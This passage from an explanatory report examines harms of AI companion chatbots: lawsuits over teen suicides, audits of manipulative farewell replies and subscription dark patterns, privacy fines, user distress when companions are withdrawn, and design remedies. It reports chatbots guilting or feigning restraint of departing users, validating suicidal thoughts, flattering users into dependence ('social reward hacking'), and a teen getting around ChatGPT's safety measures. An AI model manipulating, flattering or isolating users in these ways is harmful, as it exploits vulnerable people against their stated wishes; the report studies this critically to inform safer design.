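Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who worked on the Danish study, thinks this justifies a warning. In Aarhus University's *New research*, he calls chatbots risky for people with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, though he acknowledges that knowledge is limited. His warning seems reasonable as advice to patients, because asking someone to be careful does little harm even if the risk turns out to be small. For depression and eating disorders, the best evidence comes from simulated users, so it cannot show whether chatbots make real patients worse.

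Adolescents are thought to be more at risk because their judgement and self-control are still developing, and because late-night chats can cut into their sleep. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* applies this reasoning to psychosis, but six of the seven articles it found on AI psychosis were conceptual, and the other tested chatbots. Aquilina cites a survey of almost 11,000 people aged 13 to 17 in which a quarter had used a chatbot for mental health support. But evidence that the same replies harm teenagers more than adults is lacking. The participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments had an average age of 38, and the long trials of companions also mostly recruited adults. The evidence on teenagers comes instead from case reports, product tests and lawsuits, which tend to pick out alarming examples.

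Isolated people may be at greater risk because they have fewer friends and relatives to contradict the chatbot, as the student's sister could in the invented example. The review *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists socially isolated patients among those at risk, but bases this on an expert commentary, not on outcome data. Surveys find that many companion users are lonely, but loneliness could be why they started using companions. The reasoning is plausible, but the evidence for this group is the weakest of the three.

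Cheng and colleagues warn against assuming that agreement affects only vulnerable people, since personality, demographics and prior use of AI made little difference to how far it swayed their participants. But they measured how right participants felt and how willing they were to apologise. Almost anyone might be open to that kind of influence without being at any risk of psychosis.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

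Two lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers have drawn more attention to these risks than any experiment. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida.

Garcia alleged in her complaint that Sewell began using the app in April 2023, became withdrawn and left his school basketball team. He grew attached to several characters, especially one based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*, with which he had romantic and sexual conversations. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder. According to the complaint, Sewell told the character about his suicidal thoughts, and it later raised the subject again instead of directing him to help. In their last exchange, the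 character urged him to "come home" to it.

The legal argument was mainly about design. Garcia claimed that Character Technologies had made its characters seem like real people, offered them to children without adequate safeguards and failed to warn parents. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the characters' words were speech protected by the First Amendment. Google argued that it had not designed or run the app.

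In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also let Garcia treat the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

A judge who rules on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the decision did not establish that the app had contributed to Sewell's death. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. They did not publish the terms, and no jury heard the evidence. The ruling remains important because it gave other families a way to argue that a companion chatbot is a defective product.

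### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court that August. Adam had started using ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, for schoolwork in September 2024, and it became a confidant.

The Raines alleged in their complaint that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, validated Adam's suicidal thoughts, presented itself as understanding him better than his family did and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. They also alleged that it gave him harmful information and offered to help him write a note. By their count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did. OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nothing stopped the conversations. The Raines later amended the complaint to allege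 that the company had deliberately weakened its rules on conversations about self-harm before Adam died.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer in November 2025. It said that Adam had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times. It also argued that he had got around its safety measures and broken its terms of use, which required parental consent for under-18s and banned using the service for self-harm.

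These accounts are less contradictory than they look, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give dangerous replies in between, as Moore and colleagues found in their logs. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Its argument about misuse is weaker for a product that distressed people use every day, since a suicidal teenager testing the chatbot's limits is a foreseeable user. But Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts still matter in judging what caused his death.

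Moore and colleagues note that OpenAI announced changes to how ChatGPT responds to people at risk, and that Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI. The allegations included dependency, delusions and suicide.

### What can such cases show about cause and prevalence?

Suicide usually has several causes, and a chat log records only one part of a person's life. The log can show that a teenager asked for help and received a bad reply, but not what would have happened otherwise. Courts must still decide in each case whether a product or a company's negligence contributed enough to the death to make the company liable. A jury could reasonably find a company liable even while scientists remain unsure whether chatbots raise the suicide rate.

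Lawsuits are even weaker evidence of prevalence. Suppose that a million teenagers use a companion and that 10 in every 100,000 people their age die by suicide in a year. About 100 of these users would die by suicide that year even if the app had no effect, and some would have talked to it about how they felt. If the app increased the risk by a tenth, there would be about 110 deaths, and no one could reliably identify the additional 10 from the chat logs. If it prevented some deaths, as 30 Replika users in Maples and colleagues' survey suggested, those cases would never reach a court.

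Lawsuits are better evidence of whether a company could have acted than of whether its chatbot caused a crisis. If OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of a boy's messages, as the Raines allege, the company could have noticed that he was in danger. Failing to respond could be serious even if the chatbot did not make him suicidal.

Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised records of harmful incidents and of borderline cases, in which a worrying pattern of use led to no reported harm. Independent researchers could then compare users who came to harm with those who did not.

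## What power does a company have over an attached user?

A company can shape what its companion chatbot says when a user tries to leave. It can also store what the user has confided, and change or delete the companion without asking. Every online business has some of this power, but a dissatisfied customer can usually go elsewhere, which is harder for someone who feels they would be abandoning a friend. The best evidence of harm is that users have repeatedly been distressed when companies changed or ended their companions. Experiments also show that a chatbot can delay people who try to leave, though typically by about a minute and among participants who had just started using it.

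### Manipulative goodbyes

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, which gives it a last chance to keep them talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 23% of conversations on Cleverbot and about 12% in two other collections. The share passed 50% in the longest conversations. Knox and colleagues list a lack of natural endpoints as a potentially harmful trait of companions, and a goodbye is one of the few endpoints these conversations have.

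The researchers then audited how six popular apps respond to a goodbye. They used GPT-4o to simulate a user who chatted for four exchanges and then said they were leaving. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers sorted the manipulative ones by tactic.

| Tactic | Example or description | Share of manipulative replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% |
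| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 15.5% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm | 13.4% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if the user had not said it | 3.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, apparently because some replies used two tactics. PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies (59%), followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.AI (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). These five apps averaged 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies.

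The 1,200 farewells came from a fixed list and a language model wrote the rest of the user's side, although the paper's abstract describes the farewells as real. The apps' replies were real, and they came so early that they must be part of how the apps treat new users.

The audit cannot show that companies planned these replies, because a chatbot can also become clingy through training for engagement or because of the character a user has chosen. But a company can test its own app as easily as De Freitas and colleagues did, so it has little excuse for not knowing whether the app replies this way.

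### Do these goodbyes keep people talking?

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot either wished them a peaceful day or used one of five tactics from the audit. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

People who got the polite reply stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. Those promised "one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages, while the other tactics kept people for between 42 and 63 seconds. The researchers report that manipulation increased engagement by up to 14 times, but only the number of messages rose by roughly that much, and it started close to zero. The most effective tactic kept people about 82 seconds longer than the polite reply.

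The promise of more information made people curious, and the other tactics made some people angry enough to write back. Enjoyment was not why they stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people replied to a manipulative goodbye. About 75% of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it. After the chatbot pretended to grab one person's arm, that person offered to come back after eight that evening.

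In another experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, so the tactic doesn't depend on attachment. Neither experiment shows what happens after months with the same companion. Guilt had no detectable effect on strangers, but it might have a much larger effect on a user who believes the companion needs them.

### Selling through the relationship

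A companion can also help sell things. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025, they followed the same script as a new user of each app, signing up, exploring the free features, buying a subscription and then cancelling it. Two researchers independently annotated recordings of the later stages and compared their annotations.

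The researchers looked for "dark patterns", designs that benefit the company at the user's expense by manipulating information or choices, intentionally or not. They also recorded human-like features, stereotypes and erotic content.

| App | Dark patterns | Human-like features | Stereotypes and erotica |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replika | 63 | 51 | 2 |
| Linky | 59 | 18 | 33 |
| HiWaifu | 53 | 19 | 3 |
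| Paradot | 51 | 58 | 13 |
| Nomi | 50 | 25 | 4 |

Many of the dark patterns are also common in free mobile games. Apps showed a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny cross, hid prices until the user had tried a feature, and sold their own virtual currency, which makes spending harder to track. Linky placed its daily rewards on the subscription screen and offered a game in which users paid to draw random cards.

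Other tactics depended on the relationship. Paradot told the user it was creating memories, then asked for an upgrade when the user tried to see them. Replika displayed the companion's image behind its subscription screens and had the companion express pleasure when the user bought it something. Three apps tracked the relationship in levels, which could unlock features such as greater intimacy.

The researchers also told each companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's companion begged them not to go and said it would miss them deeply, while those on Linky and Replika asked why. HiWaifu's companion made a mildly guilt-inducing remark but walked away, and Paradot's sent only a picture of itself. These were single replies, so they don't show how often each app behaves this way.

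Linky produced most of the stereotypes and erotica, largely through sexualised images of women. Some of its characters also suggested incest. The researchers had registered as a man looking for a woman, but such content began to appear before they stated a preference. Paradot charged more for white skin tones than for any other.

The counts are a poor way to rank the apps, because annotators can find more in an app with more screens. The researchers didn't run the same test on games or dating apps, so the study cannot show that companion apps are unusually manipulative. It does show how a company can use the relationship as part of a sales pitch. All five apps' terms of use implied that users were responsible for what the chatbot produced and for their own safety.

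### What attached users give away

Attachment encourages people to disclose more. People become close partly by exchanging confidences, so a companion that shares an invented worry encourages the user to confide in return. A companion with a memory also rewards disclosure, because it can give better advice about a divorce if it knows what happened. And people who turn to a companion for comfort tend to do so when they have something painful to discuss. Disclosure can also strengthen attachment, which may lead to further disclosure.

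The British and Google DeepMind trials support parts of this account, as people were slightly more comfortable confiding in a friendly chatbot and revealed more to one with a memory. Some apps also ask for intimate information directly. Rauh and colleagues found that Replika began with a long survey about the user's desires and mental health. It also showed a "diary" of what the companion had supposedly done and thought, and some entries seemed designed to draw out personal details.

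A company with these records could learn when a user feels lonely and what reassures them, and time its offers accordingly. Rauh and colleagues did not test whether any app does this. But the privacy policies of Linky and Nomi allowed the companies to use data for "any purpose", which the researchers consider a breach of EU law.

### The Italian case against Replika's maker

The best-known privacy case began in February 2023, when the Italian data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. It cited reports that children could reach sexual content on the app. In April 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million. Its announcement, Garante privacy's *AI* (2025), gives three main grounds, all describing the position on 2 February 2023:

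- Luka had not identified a legal basis for its uses of personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires one for every use, such as the person's consent or the need to fulfil a contract.
- Its privacy policy was inadequate in several respects.
- It had no way of checking users' ages, although it claimed to exclude children.

Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Replika chatbot provider Luka EUR 5 million* explains that Replika's privacy policy referred vaguely to consent, contracts and legal authorisation, without specifying which applied to each use of data. Users therefore could not tell what Luka was entitled to do with a confession. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *AI*, lists breaches of the GDPR's rules on lawfulness (Articles 5 and 6), informing users (Articles 12 and 13), and the company's responsibility and data protection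 by design (Articles 24 and 25).

The authority also found that Replika's newer age checks were still deficient, and it opened a second investigation into how Luka had trained the underlying model. Luka appealed against the fine. In March 2026 a Rome court annulled the authority's €15 million fine on OpenAI, largely on a procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). Luka's fine may therefore be annulled too.

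None of the three grounds concerned attachment. The authority could ask whether Luka had a lawful reason to store what a user had confided, but it published no findings on whether the companion had coaxed the user into sharing it.

### Three ways to lose a companion

A company's most complete power over an attached user is its ability to decide whether the companion continues to exist. Knox and colleagues count a companion's vulnerability to product closure as a potentially harmful trait, but users can also feel a loss if the companion changes while the app stays open. Four of the five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined reserved the right to change their terms immediately and without notice.

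*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collects 30 cases from February 2023 to May 2026 in which a company changed, restricted or ended companions that people were already using. Three of the best-known cases differ in what users lost and how much warning they had.

| Companion | What the company did | Notice | What users could do afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replika | Removed erotic role-play in February 2023 | None | Existing users could restore the earlier version from late March |
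| Soulmate | Closed the whole service | About a week | Some tried to recreate their companion on another platform |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Removed the model in August 2025, brought it back for a fee, then retired it in February 2026 | About two weeks before the final retirement | Users could copy memories and traits to another model |

Replika companions that had engaged in sexual conversation now responded to it with "let's change the subject". Many users felt rejected, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention services. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared forum posts from before and after the change. Negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. The share of posts containing terms linked to mental health problems rose from 0.13% to 0.65%, though the counts were small,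 at 4 posts before the change and 63 after.

Do and colleagues summarise a study by Banks, who collected 58 users' accounts of the closure of Soulmate. Most found the closure emotionally complex, and they often described it as a literal or metaphorical death. They had a week to prepare, but the company gave them no practical help with the transition.

Unlike both, GPT-4o was built as a general-purpose assistant. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, some users protested that they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, then announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model on 13 February, the day before Valentine's Day. The Guardian reported that users could reproduce their companions' memories and quirks on other models but found that nothing compared with the original. Users can therefore feel that they have lost a companion even if they keep a copy of every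 conversation.

De Freitas and colleagues call this identity discontinuity, and tested it by asking 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Users rated how much they would mourn the original companion at 51 out of 100 if the update made it cold, and at 8 if nothing changed. Being able to restore the old version reduced the rating from 51 to 39. Even an improvement could cause a sense of loss. In another experiment, people imagined that their companion had become capable of loving 600 other users at once, and their average rating was 40. These ratings are predictions, and people may react differently to a real update.

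### How much distress do disruptions cause?

Do and colleagues measured reactions to 19 of the 30 cases using 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each disruption to 14 days after it. Automatic classifiers estimated the daily share of posts that expressed anxiety, suicidal thoughts and other kinds of distress. For most of these measures, a simplified version of the statistical model is:

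log-odds of distress = baseline + existing trend + background changes + jump + change in trend

The odds are the chance that a post expresses distress divided by the chance that it does not. The last two terms apply only after the disruption begins. The researchers estimated background changes from forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, so that a general rise in anxious posts would not count as an effect of losing a companion.

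The table shows the jump for an average disruption, and how much larger it was when users lost features that supported the relationship or received no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old model. A dash means the researchers reported no clear effect.

| Expression in posts | Average change in odds | Extra change if relationship features were lost | Extra change without practical help |
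| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anxiety | +10.1% | – | – |
| Stress | +5.8% | +12.3% | – |
| Suicidal thoughts | +11.5% | +45.6% | – |
| Loneliness | – | +35.2% | +49.2% |
| Depression | – | +9.7% | +7.7% |

These are relative changes. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before a disruption, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2%. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 1% to a rise of 25%. Stress declined gradually after the initial jump, and the study stops after two weeks, so it cannot show how long people grieved.

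The results do not show that individual users became more distressed. Upset people have more reason to post after a disruption, which raises the share of distressed posts even if nobody's mental health has changed. The total number of posts per day on Replika's forums quadrupled. The sample also leans towards unpopular changes, because a case counted only if there was a documented backlash or users had lost their companion altogether.

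The comparison between disruptions is more useful to companies. Losing part of the relationship was associated with more distress on most measures, and it could happen while the app was still running. Replika's update, for example, removed a single feature but changed what many users regarded as a romantic partner. Yet users got no practical help in 22 of the 30 disruptions and no adequate warning in 20.

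### When a safety fix causes grief

Half of the disruptions had a safety or regulatory reason, although this category also includes copyright claims and app-store rules. For example, Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s protected teenagers from replies that could harm them, but it also took away companions that some of them relied on. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, expect more such losses as governments require protections for vulnerable users.

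People can mourn a relationship that was hurting them, so grief does not show that a fix was wrong. GPT-4o is an especially difficult case because some users loved its warmth, but it was also the main model in the delusional conversations that Moore and colleagues studied. Retiring it may have protected some people and left others grieving. However, Do and colleagues classify its first removal as ordinary product development, so OpenAI cannot simply claim safety as the reason.

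A safety reason does not justify every way of changing a chatbot. The Italian authority was concerned about children and personal data, but Luka removed erotic role-play for adults worldwide. Two years later, the authority still considered the age checks deficient, so the problem that led to a painful loss for adults remained at least partly unsolved. Better age checks from the start might have spared many of them that loss.

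The longer a company waits to remove a risky feature from a companion, the harder the decision becomes, because more users will have become attached to that version. Their distress at losing it is then an argument for keeping the feature. The decision would have been easier before release, when no users were attached.

### Are engagement and loyalty ordinary commercial aims?

Companies can reply that every business wants customers to come back. A chatbot's promise of "one more thing" serves much the same purpose as a television cliffhanger, and few people think viewers need protection from cliffhangers. Many users also value their companions. Even *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025), which argues that these products exploit loneliness, acknowledges research suggesting that they offer cheap and accessible emotional support. In the app-store reviews that Rauh and colleagues analysed,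 users praised human-like features somewhat more often than they complained about them.

Users also have some power over companies. Mentions of refunds on Replika's forums rose from 3 posts to 321 after the update, and Luka partly reversed the update within seven weeks. OpenAI also temporarily brought GPT-4o back after protests. These reversals show that organised users can influence a company that needs their money. Soulmate's users had no such influence because the service was closing.

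Competition also seems to punish manipulation unevenly. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people one of the chatbot's goodbyes and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 for a neutral goodbye and 74 when the chatbot pretended to restrain the user. The "one more thing" tactic, which kept people longest, averaged 43. That was not significantly different from the neutral goodbye, so the tactic carried no clear commercial penalty.

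The commercial defence is strong when people return because they enjoy a companion and could easily leave. It is much weaker for tactics that begin after someone has said they want to go, because the company is then working against the customer's stated choice. Attachment weakens it further because, unlike a viewer who tires of one drama and can watch another, a user who leaves an app may have to give up a companion that no competitor can supply.

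## What could designers change?

Designers could change how they train a companion, how it talks, what the app lets people do and what the company looks for in users' conversations. Many of these changes are technically simple, but researchers have tested few of them on people who are already attached to a companion. Most published measurements describe a chatbot's replies, so they cannot show whether its users became less dependent or less lonely.

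### When is a relationship with an AI appropriate?

Designers first need some idea of their goal. In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) propose a minimum standard based on four values from human relationships. They try only to identify inappropriate relationships, and leave each user to decide what an ideal one would be. Their standard applies to any assistant used over a long period, including ChatGPT.

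| Value | What it requires | How a companion could fall short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit | The relationship does not consistently do the user more harm than good | It abuses the user or gives dangerous advice |
| Flourishing | The user has room to become the person they want to be | It always agrees, so the user never has to reconsider or compromise |
| Autonomy | The user makes informed choices, free from manipulation | It exploits the user's affection to influence what they do |
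| Care | Someone takes responsibility for needs the user depends on it to meet | The company closes it without helping the user |

The company is responsible for caring for users, because a chatbot can only imitate concern. Manzini and colleagues argue that a company whose users depend on it for basic needs, such as companionship, has duties similar in spirit to those of doctors and therapists. It should reduce the harm to users if it ends the service, and it should not try to meet needs outside its expertise.

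This standard allows for attachment. A widower who talks to a companion every night and still sees his friends could have an appropriate relationship with it. But the values can conflict when an adult knowingly chooses a companion that never disagrees, because respect for autonomy favours allowing the choice while concern for flourishing counts against it. Manzini and colleagues do not think users have to treat an AI as a tool for self-improvement. They also acknowledge that some people want an AI because it is unlike a person, which limits how much designers can learn from human relationships.

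### Training for results that take weeks to appear

Preference training usually rewards replies that people liked moments after reading them. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that these immediate reactions are a poor guide once a person has a relationship with an AI. Standard methods treat the user's preferences as fixed, but a companion can change both what the user wants and how they judge its replies. For example, someone who used to see friends every weekend might come to prefer staying in with a companion. They would then rate the companion highly for satisfying that preference, even if it had helped to create it.

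Their alternative, socioaffective alignment, means aligning an AI with a person's goals while accounting for how the AI and the person influence each other. They call the corresponding failure "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues, such as flattery, to shape the user's preferences in ways that earn a short-term reward at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing. This can happen even if neither the company nor the user intends it.

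Socioaffective alignment raises three dilemmas:

- Should a companion give users what they want now, or challenge them if that would serve them better later?
- How can users' choices remain their own if the companion keeps influencing what they want?
- How can a companion offer good company without weakening the user's relationships with people?

Kirk and colleagues link these dilemmas to the psychological needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness (a sense of belonging). Someone who dreads phone calls might want a companion to script every call. Practising the calls together would be less comfortable but could leave the person more capable. Kirk and colleagues do not say how much present comfort a designer should give up for a future benefit, and they do not test a way to train a companion to provide one.

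A company could try by adapting the experiments Chai ran on user retention. It would give random groups different versions of a companion, then ask them weeks later about their loneliness, sleep and time with friends. The differences are likely to be small. In the British trial, friendly and cold chatbots had the same effect on emotional health to within about 0.05 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

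n = 15.7 / d²

people. If d is 0.05, that is about 6,300 people per version. Chai had at least 10,000 in each of its groups, so a large app could run such a test. Working out which of the hundreds of replies in a month had helped would take far more data.

Users would face regular questions about their private lives. Training directly on their answers could also backfire, because a model rewarded for reported wellbeing might learn to persuade people that they feel fine. A model rewarded for shorter use could learn to be unpleasant. It is probably safer for a company to use long-term results to choose between a few versions before a wide release than to train the model to maximise the score.

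### Making a companion less relationship-seeking

Changing how a companion talks is easier. Making it less friendly should generally reduce attachment, but toning down a very effusive companion might increase it, because attachment in the British trial peaked at a moderate level of friendliness.

Making chatbots colder also has drawbacks. In a study by De Freitas and colleagues, a caring chatbot relieved loneliness far better than a formal one. People who miss that warmth may move to an app with fewer safeguards. It is unclear how many would, but some users of Soulmate and GPT-4o tried to recreate their companions on other systems after losing them.

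A better approach is to target particular behaviours, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings or presenting itself as better than human friends. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) introduces a benchmark for measuring them. The researchers analysed 53 posts about companionship from a ChatGPT forum and identified common themes, such as users naming the chatbot, grieving or preferring it to people. Language models then wrote 368 messages on these themes. The researchers sent each message to four chatbots and had another model, Qwen-3, rate the replies for eight behaviours.

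Four of the behaviours reinforce companionship: agreeing excessively, making human-like claims, trying to prolong the conversation and encouraging isolation. The other four maintain boundaries: referring the user to other people, deferring to professionals, mentioning the limits of a program and declining a human role.

All four chatbots reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries. The tendency was strongest in Google's Gemma-3 and weakest in Microsoft's Phi-4, with OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in between. Encouraging isolation was the rarest reinforcing behaviour. When users expressed love or friendship, Claude was the most likely to point them towards other people and to resist being treated as a person. When they disclosed a vulnerability, such as loneliness or grief, Claude and Gemma-3 set the fewest boundaries.

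Kaffee and colleagues conclude that boundaries weaken as users become more vulnerable, but a reply with fewer boundaries is not always worse. When a user with anxiety and depression called their conversations a lifesaver, Phi-4 recommended a mental health professional, while Claude told them their feelings were valid. A good listener might do both, in either order, but the benchmark ends after one reply and so can't show whether a model would go on to do the other.

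INTIMA's results describe models from mid-2025. Longer replies were more likely to show any of the behaviours. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) made the scoring more robust by using three models as judges. The judges each gave a different rating in only about 1.6% of cases, though they could still share a bias. A chatbot could earn a good score simply by being distant, so INTIMA is most useful for finding replies that a designer should review.

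### Honesty and encouragement to see other people

A companion should not claim to be human, even though users who know that it is artificial still become attached. Telling users once that it is artificial does them little harm, but repeated reminders could hurt. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that when a user is repeatedly distressed about the relationship, the app could remind them that a companion's memory or personality may change. They did not test this. The reminder would be true, but someone who has just said they have nobody else might hear it as a threat of abandonment. It would be kinder to explain these possible changes when the user signs up, before they become attached.

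Encouraging human contact can go wrong in the same way. In the donated chats, a chatbot suggested therapy to a woman who could not afford it. A companion could instead ask whether she would like to text a friend she had mentioned, which is free and easier to do that evening.

### What OpenAI did about emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update made with help from more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to recognise signs that someone was becoming exclusively attached to it at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The company estimated that 0.03% of messages indicated heightened attachment. It also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models.

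In OpenAI's example, a user says they would rather talk to AI than to real people. ChatGPT answers, "I'm here to add to the good things people give you, not replace them," and then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. Under INTIMA, this reply could count both as maintaining a boundary and as prolonging the conversation. The question still seems worthwhile, because the answer might show what the user finds hard about being with people.

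OpenAI published three measurements of the change:

| Method | Comparison | Result for emotional reliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate from real conversations | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | About 80% fewer undesired replies |
| Clinicians' ratings of difficult conversations (a sample of 507) | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |
| Automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations | The previous GPT-5 | 97% of replies met OpenAI's standard, up from 50% |

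All three results point to an improvement, but the clinicians' result is the most informative because it relies least on OpenAI's automated scoring. It also shows the smallest improvement, even though GPT-4o should have been easy to beat. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had already said that the first version of GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy reliance. The clinicians sometimes disagreed about what a good reply was, with agreement ranging from 71% to 77% across the mental health tests.

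OpenAI chose the difficult conversations to provoke bad replies, so the 50% figure does not mean that half of ChatGPT's ordinary replies were unacceptable. None of the measurements shows whether attached users came to rely on ChatGPT less. The company would have to follow those users after the update to find out.

### Memory, endings and breaks

Namvarpour and colleagues want users to be able to control a companion's memory, take their data elsewhere and get both technical and emotional support when they leave. The best evidence for this comes from Do and colleagues, who found more loneliness in posts when users who had lost a companion got no practical help. The Google DeepMind trial also gave tentative evidence that a written profile may compete less with human advisers than memory does. Designers could therefore let users write and correct a profile instead of having the companion remember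 everything.

Editing a chatbot's memory takes effort, and someone who believes that their friends are plotting against them has no reason to delete that claim. An exported history may contain other people's secrets, and it makes the same relationship easier to rebuild on an app with weaker safeguards. Control over deletion also matters because companies can be sold. Brinsa's blog post *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* reports a $10 million offer for Character.AI assets that included users' chat histories, on condition that the records could be transferred without asking users again.

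A more radical change would be to plan how the relationship ends. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who worried about what would happen to their companion if they could no longer talk to it. The researchers compare companions with Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s. Children were upset when neglected pets died, but some pets grew up, found a partner and left. A companion that left happily might make its user feel less guilty than one that seemed to be waiting for them to return.

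A compulsory ending might suit a companion that someone uses to get through a difficult few months. For a person who has had the same companion for years, it could be as painful as the app shutting down, and it would override their choice. A companion that accepts each goodbye without protest would give users an easy way to leave every day, with no obvious downside for them.

OpenAI has added gentle reminders to take a break during long sessions, but it did not say in its announcement whether people take the breaks or feel better for them. Shorter sessions would not necessarily make heavy users less lonely. A reminder carries little risk because users can ignore it, whereas a strict time limit could cut someone off in the middle of a crisis.

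### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day, with further reductions to follow, according to Fortune (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the change affected about 10% of the app's 20 million users. The company said it was responding to concerns about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", acknowledging that the relationship itself might be a problem.

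Teenagers could still use Stories, a feature in which they choose how the characters and plot develop. It kept some of the app's creative side without the ongoing private conversation. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes the feature as a way to keep teenagers on the site, so the company also had a commercial motive.

The ban could work only if Character.AI could tell who was under 18. While the company was preparing it, Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, warned that users entered their own date of birth and could easily fake it. Character.AI promised a new system for estimating or checking ages, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about the plan as well as praise from child-safety advocates. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many teenagers got past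 the checks, moved to other apps or were better off.

The case for banning teenagers from the app is still fairly strong, because testers had easily bypassed its protections for them and the company could not promise safe conversations. The drawback is that teenagers who had used it harmlessly or relied on it for support also lost access. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, objects to age verification and blanket bans in general, preferring parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. This objection is more convincing for a general-purpose assistant, which a teenager may also need for homework.

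OpenAI took this less restrictive approach. In August 2026 it began rolling out a stricter version of ChatGPT for teenagers (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). This version is for 13- to 17-year-olds and has stronger protections around self-harm and romantic or sexual chats, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026). OpenAI automatically moves registered users into it if its system detects that they are under 18 (Koh, 2026, *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*). The system will inevitably get some users' ages wrong, leaving some teenagers with the adult version and some adults with the restricted one.

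### Looking for patterns across conversations

Nguyen and colleagues recommend monitoring how signs of dependence recur and combine over time. A filter that checks one message at a time can catch a suicide threat, but it will usually miss growing dependence. "I love talking to you" means little on its own, but it is more worrying from someone who has also stopped seeing friends and asks the companion to make every decision.

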